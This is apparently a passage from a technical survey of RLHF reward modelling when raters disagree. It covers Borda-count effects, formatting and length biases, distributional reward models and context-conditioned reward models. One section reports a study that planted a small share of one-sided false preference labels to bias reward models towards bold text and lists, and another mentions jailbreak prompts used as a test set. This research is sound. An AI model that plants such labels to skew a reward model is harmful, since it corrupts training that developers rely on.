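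Chua and colleagues call the extra responses with majority support a "hidden consensus", but their numbers don't show that people agreed about which responses were acceptable. At least two responses had majority support for 79% of prompts. If each participant had accepted A, B and C at random, at the overall rates in the table, the figure would still have been about 81%. Participants probably weren't accepting responses at random, since they wrote reasons for their judgments and the published ones are sensible. But the 79% figure is high because people accepted responses readily, not because they shared a view of which ones deserved it.

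A person can also accept two responses and still prefer one, just as a diner can find both the soup and the fish acceptable but want the fish every time. Chua and colleagues didn't ask for a favourite, so the 70% is best read as an upper limit on how often these people would have had no preference. To find the true share, researchers would have to ask raters which responses they accept and which one they prefer, with a tie allowed.

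## What one reward does with split votes on formatting

A standard reward model gives each response one score, even when raters split evenly over it and both sides have good reasons. Raters often disagree about length and layout, so training has to combine many split votes about headings, bullet points and bold text into a single ranking. That ranking follows a known voting rule, which for some mixtures of users gives the top rank to the response that serves them worst on average.

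### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced it in the eighteenth century. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses:

BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other responses b

Response a gets a higher score than response b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled evenly, and a model that can give each response any score. Hidden context, such as the user a rater imagined, affects the scores only by changing the win rates.

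*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to language models, gives a short proof that the scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. Suppose a response wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but its score predicts only 55%. Raising the score then improves the fit, so at the best fit the predicted and actual averages are equal. Against the same set of opponents, a higher score always predicts a higher average win rate, so responses with higher win rates must have higher scores.

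A win rate doesn't record how much better one response was. A rater casts the same vote for response A whether the user they imagine would benefit slightly more from it or badly needs it. In the college admissions example, the chatbot therefore learns to leave out the Pell Grant, even though the low-income students lose far more than the others gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem by training on made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number. An option from 0.8 upwards is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average worth is also its own number. The trained scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average worth. The Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4, because half the time option 0.9 is worth nothing and loses to everything below 0.8.

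The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in which user annotators imagine don't, because a user who gains from one response often loses from another.

The theorem describes an ideal case. A real reward model scores every response with the same network, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can score a response below one that every rater considered worse.

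### Heavy, light and plain formatting

Suppose the prompt is "How do I back up my phone?" and three responses give the same steps. One has headings, nested bullets and bold text, one has a short numbered list, and one is a plain paragraph. Sixty percent of the raters imagine a user who is preparing a reference document, and 40% imagine one who wants a quick answer. Each rater picks whichever response is better for the user they imagine. The utilities in the table are invented.

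| Response | Utility for a reference document | Utility for a quick answer | Average utility | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy formatting | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% | +0.27 |
| Light formatting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 50% | 0 |
| Plain text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 40% | −0.27 |

Plain text is best on average and heavy formatting is clearly worst. But in every pair, the 60% of annotators who imagine a reference document choose the more heavily formatted response, so heavy formatting wins 60% of its comparisons and plain text wins 40%.

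By symmetry, the three scores are r, 0 and −r. The average win rate that the scores predict for heavy formatting has to equal 60%:

½ [1 / (1 + e^(−r)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))] = 0.60

This gives r ≈ 0.27. The scores predict that heavy formatting beats light formatting 57% of the time and plain text 63% of the time, but the true figure is 60% in both cases.

The ranking goes wrong because the two kinds of user have different amounts at stake. Someone preparing a reference document loses only 0.2 from getting plain text, while someone who wants a quick answer loses 1.0 from getting heavy formatting. The votes don't record the size of these losses. If formatting were only a mild nuisance to people who want a quick answer, with utilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, every rater would vote exactly as before, but heavy formatting would now be best on average, at 0.88. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more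 generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

The averages are also accurate only if the raters' guesses match the real mix of users. If most people who ask about phone backups want a quick answer, heavy formatting is an even worse choice than it appears in the table.

The example depends on raters always noticing small differences. For raters who imagine a reference document, the utilities in each pair differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, so these raters might choose less consistently than the others. If the others were perfectly consistent, heavy formatting would beat plain text only if the reference-document raters chose it more than five times in six. If every rater instead chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the table's utilities as scores, plain text would beat heavy formatting 56% of the time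 and the learned ranking would match average utility. Inconsistency can therefore help, because the votes then contain some information about the size of the utility differences. Participants in the small retest described earlier were inconsistent, giving their usual answer only about 80% of the time.

Majority voting removes that information. With enough raters per pair, the more heavily formatted response wins every merged label in the example. Halpern and colleagues point out that merging votes this way before training ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. Here the order stays the same, but the scores are no longer fixed at +0.27 and −0.27, because the merged labels look unanimous.

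The Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% who imagine a quick answer falsely said they prefer light formatting to plain text, light formatting would win 70% of its comparisons and come first. The users they imagine would then get a response worth 0.8 instead of one worth nothing. Paid raters rarely have such a motive, but users who give feedback on a chatbot they use might.

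### How the ranking depends on the alternatives

Adding a fourth response to the phone example can change which one ranks first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the ranking depends on how often each alternative appears in the comparisons, and that collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence. Their results are for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

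In their example, two equally common types of user assign these utilities:

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 appear equally often in the comparisons. Raising response 3's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes the top-ranked response from response 2 to response 1. The votes between responses 1 and 2 are almost tied, so their order depends on how well each does against response 3, and response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does. When all three are sampled equally often, making the raters' choices more random also changes the order of responses 1 and 2.

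The same thing can happen with formatting if we add a fourth response to the phone example. This response is long, wordy and unformatted, and it is worth 0.7 to someone preparing a reference document and 0.5 to someone who wants a quick answer. Everyone prefers both light formatting and plain text to it, but only 60% of raters prefer heavy formatting to it. If all four responses appear equally often, light formatting wins 67% of its comparisons and moves into first place, while heavy formatting and plain text tie at 60%, even though no rater has changed their mind about the original three. If the wordy response makes up more than a quarter of the sample, plain text overtakes heavy formatting too.

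Developers sample the alternatives from language models, which tend to produce many slight variations on the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such near-duplicates can shift the scores that standard training gives to other responses. A starting model that often writes long unformatted answers could therefore lead to a different ranking of headings and bullet points than one that rarely does, even with the same raters.

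A single reward doesn't always favour the response that divides people. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises over divisive responses, and light formatting wins this way once the wordy response is present. In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and one third slightly prefer a medium one. The medium summary ranks first even though it has the lowest average utility.

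Shirali and colleagues also tried this on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They grouped the respondents by political leaning and estimated how much each group valued each answer. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although every group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the alternatives changed the winner. The researchers picked this question as an illustration but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

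### From a small gap in scores to a habit

In the original three-response example, the gap between heavy and light formatting is only 0.27, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a strong habit. The penalty for straying from the starting model is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of a response y is proportional to

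π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score. Dividing by a small β magnifies the differences between scores.

Suppose the starting model uses the three formats equally often and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the ratio of heavy to light formatting by e^2.7, or about 15. The trained model then uses heavy formatting 93% of the time, light formatting 6% and plain text less than 1%. With β at 1, heavy formatting's share would be only 43%. With β at 0.1, even a model that began with 90% plain text and 5% each of the other formats would end up using heavy formatting 87% of the time.

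From the equal start, average utility falls from 0.78 to 0.62, so training on these votes leaves users worse off on average than no training. Utility rises slightly for users preparing a reference document, from 0.90 to 0.99, but falls from 0.60 to 0.05 for those who want a quick answer.

The 93% figure is calculated from invented utilities and isn't an estimate for any real chatbot. The experiments below test separate parts of the argument, but none of them both recorded which user the raters imagined and then trained a language model on their votes.

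### Scores on pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less decisive about response pairs that annotators disagree on. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. They also had an LLM judge compare the same test pairs. The reward model columns show the average probability the model gave the response it favoured, and the last column shows how often the judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

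| Dataset | How raters voted | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels | Judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| | Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| | Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| | Most called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 75.1% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
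| | Diverging | 72.2% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| | Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 73.1% | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| | Most called a tie | 67.3% | 63.1% | 51.9% |

On MultiPref, the reward models are about as confident when raters diverge as when nobody objects. On HelpSteer2, they are three or four points less confident when raters diverge. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small gap between the two responses' scores to identify pairs that divide raters. This worked slightly worse than guessing, since a diverging pair had the smaller gap in only 44% to 49% of comparisons with a non-diverging pair, and guessing would give 50%.

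Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward models pick a side when preferences diverge. This seems right for the models trained on majority labels. The models trained on every label fail to tell divided pairs from agreed ones, more than they exaggerate the agreement on divided pairs. A 66% prediction is reasonable for a pair that splits raters three to one, but the average prediction is only 67% for pairs on which nobody opposed the winner, which is much too low. A language model trained on these scores therefore gets the same push towards the favoured response in both cases.

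The LLM judge's figures are less certain. With 178 diverging and 127 agreed pairs from MultiPref, the difference between 73.8% and 73.1% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, the judge was seven points less likely to name a winner on diverging pairs, which could also be chance. The judge was able to call ties, and did so on many of the pairs that most raters called a tie. It apparently distinguishes pairs where raters see no difference from pairs where they strongly disagree, as it should, but it treats strong disagreement like agreement.

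Judges may also penalise a model for asking about missing context. Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on underspecified prompts from the CocoNot dataset. On average, it gave 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. They also looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, an evaluation built from real user requests. Among the underspecified prompts they found, a model asked for clarification in six cases and lost five. If developers train on such scores, their models will learn to guess what the user wants when a short question could have settled it.

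These experiments cover all kinds of disagreement, not just disagreement about formatting. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, looked at style more directly by simulating 60 raters. Twenty wanted concise answers (20 to 35 words), twenty wanted detailed answers (60 to 90 words), and twenty wanted technical, formal answers (40 to 60 words). They made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single small reward model matched the best-served group's choices 56.2% of the time, and the other two groups' choices 41.2% and 40.3%.

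Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as a majority group dominating the reward, which is odd because they describe three groups of the same size. A bigger problem is that the reward model was right only 46.9% of the time overall, slightly below chance. A reward that had learned the average preference well would match at least half of the votes, because the majority choice in each comparison gets at least half. The model may have learned almost nothing from so few comparisons, in which case the differences between groups could be largely accidental. The team also didn't train a language model on the scores. The result illustrates how a single reward can fit some groups better than others, but it's weak evidence about how much this happens in practice.

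### How much people like formatting

In the phone example, 60% of votes favour the more heavily formatted response in every pair. A large set of real votes suggests a smaller lean towards formatting. The votes come from Compar:IA, a French government website where people submit their own prompts and vote between responses from two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes, excluding ties, on 116 models. They added formatting to a Bradley-Terry model that also accounts for which models wrote the responses.

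| Formatting | Change in the odds of winning, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% |
| Lists | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (could be chance) |

A 19% increase in the odds would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest only from 50% to 54%. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and language features such as vocabulary variety, the increase for bold text fell to 11%, or a chance of just under 53%. These figures are associations. Answers with more bold text may also be better organised in ways the analysis didn't measure, so they might still win those votes without it.

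Even an average preference this small could make a model much more likely to use bold text. If bold text caused the 19% increase and a reward model learned that effect exactly, the score would rise by 0.17 for each standard deviation of bold text. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, a response with one more standard deviation of bold text would become 5.7 times as likely as before, relative to an otherwise identical response, or 2.8 times as likely with the 11% figure. Nobody has tested this by training a model on the French votes.

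When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the model rankings for formatting, Mistral's large model from December 2025 fell from 3rd place to 24th. But comparisons with other benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, so the voters who favoured heavily formatted answers may have had good reasons.

The French voters had written the prompts themselves, so they didn't have to imagine a user. A single reward trained on their votes would still combine the needs and tastes of many people who want different formats, but adding a description of the user to the voting page wouldn't give the voters any new information.

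An average preference can also hide large differences between people. A 3.5% increase in the odds for emoji could mean that nearly everyone is almost indifferent, or that many people like emoji and almost as many dislike them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated that 46% of users dislike emoji. With the accuracy of the response held fixed, users differed most on links, emoji and tables, followed by hedging, length and bold text. Most users lean the same way on length, and only 9% prefer shorter responses. These estimates come from different users than the French votes, but they make it likely that the near-zero average for emoji reflects a split rather than indifference.

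According to the same study, a user with average tastes would choose a response with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A reward model trained on such users' choices could raise a response's score almost as much for a change in layout as for correcting moderate errors.

### When LLM judges prefer markdown

Many developers use LLM judges in place of human raters, and several of these judges choose formatted responses more often than people do. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold text. Two people judged 30 of these pairs by which response they would prefer to read and use, and they chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the models chose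 markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased, because they prefer markdown much more often than people do. But the rates can differ even if the judges have learned human preferences accurately. Suppose that on every pair, 57% of people would prefer markdown. A judge that always picks the more popular response would then choose markdown on all 30 pairs. It would match the majority each time but never choose the format that 43% of people prefer.

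The two people agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. If markdown had clearly suited some questions and prose others, they should have agreed much more often. Their low agreement is consistent with a close split on nearly every pair, so the judges may have been turning a small majority into a near-certain choice.

The evidence is thin, though. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 percentage points, and one of the two people was Soumik himself. A third person picked whichever response came first on all 30 pairs, so Soumik excluded those answers. The judges' preferences also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but in creative writing Claude showed no overall preference and Gemini only a mild one. Soumik acknowledges that for technical content the judges may be responding to a real advantage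 in readability.

### Formatting bias without disagreement

A reward model can also learn to favour formatting when raters agree. Raters who follow NVIDIA's rule to prefer the better-formatted response will consistently favour formatting in their labels, whoever they imagine is asking.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a sign of this in the Skywork collection, which developers had used to train several leading open reward models. In the 2,500 preference pairs they examined, when only one response had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. They then had GPT-4o rewrite responses into pairs that differed mainly in structure. The models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

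Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 rewritten pairs, and the reward models chose the structured version about as often as the human majorities did. The models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of these pairs, less than for any other feature in the study, such as jargon or vagueness. The jump from 65.5% to 89.5% therefore doesn't seem to come from reward models exaggerating a modest human preference. The 65.5% is probably lower because the original responses differed in many other ways, and a better answer without a list often beats a worse one with a list. When the team trained the reward models to favour structure less, the models' disagreement with people on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

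Comparing reward models with majority votes still hides some disagreement. If each annotator chose the structured version 80% of the time, a majority of three annotators would choose it about 90% of the time. The individual votes would show how many people the other version suits better.

According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), one-sided labels on less than 1% of the training data can be enough to create a strong bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, adding false labels that always favoured formatting to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In about 500 of the training pairs (0.7%), a response in bold beat an identical one without bold, and in about 1,000 others (1.4%), a response laid out as a list beat the same response without the list.

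| Reward model | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the false labels | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Trained without them | 49.0% | 52.5% |

So few labels can have such a large effect because the responses in ordinary preference pairs usually differ in content as well as formatting, and the reward model can fit those labels using the content. The added pairs are nearly the only ones that isolate formatting, and their labels all favor the same formatting.

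Li and colleagues tested one-sided labels rather than split votes. Real disagreement would usually produce a weaker pattern. If 60% of raters prefer the formatted version of every pair, a majority vote of three raters favours it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five favours it 68% of the time.

But even these weaker labels could give the formatted version a high win rate, because the rates in the table measure only how often it scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would score the formatted version slightly higher every time, for a win rate of 100%. Predicting how a language model would behave after training on the scores also requires knowing the size of the gap and the strength of the KL penalty.

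*From Lists to Emojis* provides some evidence that language models pick up such biases. The bias carried over to the final responses when the researchers generated several candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, and when they repeatedly trained a model on preferences between its own responses. They explain that changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

A reward model can learn to prefer longer responses even when the labels don't favour them. In the preference data that Li and colleagues used to study length, chosen responses averaged 623 tokens (word fragments) and rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. A standard reward model trained on this data still tended to score longer responses higher on a separate test, with a correlation of 0.53. Longer responses in that test may also have been better, which would account for some of the correlation. The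 rest would have to come from how the reward model generalises, since the raters hadn't favoured longer responses overall.

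## Reward models that represent disagreement

A standard reward model can give the same score to a response that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half the raters love and the other half dislike. Distributional reward models can distinguish these cases by predicting a spread of scores for each response. Context-conditioned reward models instead take a description of the user, or of what the user needs, as input along with the prompt and response. A developer can use the spread to see that people disagree about a response, but needs context about users to decide who should get it.

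### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two distributional reward models. Their mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, it wins only 63% of the time. Training works as it does for the Bradley-Terry model. The network can learn σ from comparisons because a divisive response sometimes loses to weak opponents and sometimes beats strong ones.

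Their categorical model outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. To find the chance that A beats B, it adds the probability that A scores higher to half the probability that the scores are equal. In both models, the spread of scores represents hidden context, such as differences among raters, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use explained variance:

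r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means that the responses alone account for all the variation in scores. For the three phone-backup formats in the previous section, the true utilities give an r² of 0.16, because a format's value depends much more on who the user is than on which format it is.

The measure was tested on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless assistants. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model was not given the standard used for each comparison.

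| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected that the labels mixed two standards. But their r² values for the helpfulness labels alone differ by 0.26, so r² is better for comparing datasets under one model than for estimating how much of the variation comes from hidden context. The two standards also conflict much more than a novice's and an expert's needs usually do.

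A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that some people would find terrible. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores cut that share to 20% with the mean-and-variance model and 13% with the categorical one. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

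The same caution would rule out heavy formatting in the phone example if the model had learned the true utilities, but votes may not be enough to learn them. The more heavily formatted response wins every pair 60–40. A mean-and-variance model can fit those votes almost perfectly by giving heavy formatting a much wider spread than the other two formats, or equally well by giving plain text the wide spread. Heavy formatting has the highest mean in both cases, and a cautious developer might drop plain text, which is the best format on average.

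Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the scale of the scores is also ambiguous, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change explained variance, which is a ratio, but it means that a standard deviation of 2 has no fixed meaning.

Their remedy is to add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution values for the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

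σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes the lower one 60% of the time and the higher one 40% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Fang and colleagues report better results than other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they created the labels by applying cut-offs to scores from another reward model or an LLM judge. The scale therefore depends on one model's scores, and the labels don't measure how many people would call a response good.

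### Using ties and strength of preference

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance model so that it also learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer a response. They treat the difference between two responses' scores as normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. These fixed cut-offs also remove the ambiguity of scale that Fang and colleagues found.

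The table shows why the extra labels help. In both rows the two responses have equal means, so a standard reward model would predict a 50–50 vote for each pair.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The correlation ρ accounts for raters who judge two similar responses alike. If the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 when the scores are independent, but only 1.3 when ρ is 0.8. The model can therefore predict a tie between two near-copies of a divisive joke while still predicting that raters disagree about the joke. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They trained the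 model to minimise the KL divergence between its predicted labels and the raters' actual labels, so a pair with two strong votes on each side pushes the model towards predicting a wide spread.

Another model, a classifier for HelpSteer2, predicts what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is zero if everyone gives a 3, and 0.09 if 30% give a 1 and 30% give a 5.

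They tested how well each model identifies diverging pairs using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The single-score models again use a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement, and the mean-and-variance models also use wide spreads. Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts correctly. All the models are from 2024, and those without a name in the table are built on Llama 3 8B.

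| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
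| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The distributional models detect some of the disagreement that single scores miss, and Zhang and colleagues' version does so without losing accuracy. The test sets are small, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. A score of 0.58 is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the classifier's lead over that score could be luck.

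An AUROC of 0.65 is also modest in practice. Suppose 24% of pairs diverge, as in HelpSteer2, and the divisiveness scores follow normal distributions. If a developer flagged the highest-scoring 10% of pairs, about 44% of the flagged pairs would diverge. That is accurate enough to help decide which pairs to buy more votes for, but too inaccurate for deleting pairs automatically.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't show that raters form two groups, whatever its standard deviation. In the phone example, 60% of users value heavy formatting at 1 and the rest value it at 0, but a normal distribution with the right mean and spread peaks at 0.6, a value no user assigns. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a method borrowed from image generation. The model starts from a random number and removes noise in steps, guided by a language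 model's internal representation of the prompt and response, until it arrives at a score. Repeating this many times produces a histogram that can take any shape.

Wang and colleagues compared their model's predicted scores with repeated human ratings and found that the predictions formed several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. One version of the model learns only from preference pairs, using artificial target scores that put the winner of each pair one point above the loser. In that version, two peaks could also mean that similar responses beat weak rivals and lost to strong ones.

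Even a reward model that perfectly predicted two peaks in annotators' preferences couldn't identify which group the current user belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench evaluation, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. More information about the user could settle many of the 8 but probably few of the 21, and a person had to read the prompts to tell them apart. Pitis and colleagues object to distributional models for this reason. In their RPR dataset, every preference reverses in another context, so a model without the context should give the two responses in each pair an even chance of being preferred, whatever spread it predicts for their scores.

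### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues propose working out the context first and then judging the responses in it. Their error bound shows when this should help. A simpler form of the bound, for one rater and one imagined user, appeared earlier.

Let Δ_z be the true gap in utility between two responses in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. The model's estimates of these are D_z and q(z). Averaged over contexts, the true and estimated gaps are

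Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z and D = Σ q(z) D_z

Subtracting one from the other, and then adding and subtracting Σ p(z) D_z, gives

Δ − D = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − D_z) + Σ D_z (p(z) − q(z))

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − D_z| + Σ |D_z| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum on the right-hand side is the error from judging wrongly when the context is known, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context.

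In the drug-dose example, the technical response's true advantage is −1 point for novices and 5 for experts, and 80% of those asking are novices. A model might instead estimate advantages of −0.8 and 4 and put the share of novices at 95%. It would then rate the technical response 0.56 points worse on average, when the response is actually 0.2 points better, an error of 0.76. The bound is 1.08, of which 0.36 comes from misjudging the responses and 0.72 from misjudging who is asking. The actual error is smaller because the misjudgments for novices and experts partly cancel. In this case, a developer would gain more from learning about the users than from improving the model's judgment of the responses.

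The amount of detail in the context determines whether the difficulty lies in judging the responses or in finding the context. With no context, all of the error comes from judging. If the context names the better response, judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as the original task. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth, and they suggest paying raters to write down context rather than to rank more responses to ambiguous prompts.

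### How well models use context

The plan requires reward models that respond to context. This table shows how often models from 2023 and 2024 matched the labels in RPR, a synthetic dataset generated with GPT-4 Turbo.

| | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
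| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral model on about 34,000 examples from RPR's training set and an ordinary preference dataset. The fine-tuned model interpreted GPT-4 Turbo's scenarios far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, probably in part because it had become familiar with how GPT-4 Turbo builds a contrast. On Multifaceted Bench, a similar dataset that other researchers made, the model's accuracy when given context rose only from 67.9% to 78.7% after fine-tuning.

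Some models largely ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction that responses should be nonsense and ratings should be random, which should have reduced agreement with the original labels to 50%. Prometheus-2, an evaluation model built to apply stated criteria, still agreed with 88% of the labels in one benchmark. When instructed to prefer bad responses, the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct picked the original winner 87% of the time. The fine-tuned model did so 29% of the time, while a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have been close to zero. Real users wouldn't give these instructions, but the results show that a model can score high with context even if it would have given the same answer without it.

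Results on real votes are less encouraging. The test used 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context from the prompt and the responses, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%, well within the margin of error. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the context it wrote partly gives the answer away, so this figure doesn't measure how much the user's actual context would help. The small gain from the unaided guess fits the bound, since the ability to judge well in a given context helps little when the context is unknown.

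Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found something similar with newer models. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers those points and one that avoids them. Reward models and LLM judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the right response at most 75.94% of the time.

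In the main test, the models received no information about the user, although Ma and colleagues present the results as a failure to personalise. If the responses had differed only in personal preference, the models should have scored 50%. They scored higher partly because the tailored responses were also better in general. People rated the tailored responses between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

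In a separate experiment in the same study, adding ten items from the user's history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate than giving them no context. When another trained model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the no-context level. The reward models were nearly perfect when they had the user's true criteria. So these models can apply criteria well, but they are less good at inferring them from a person's past questions.

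### Inferring a profile from past choices

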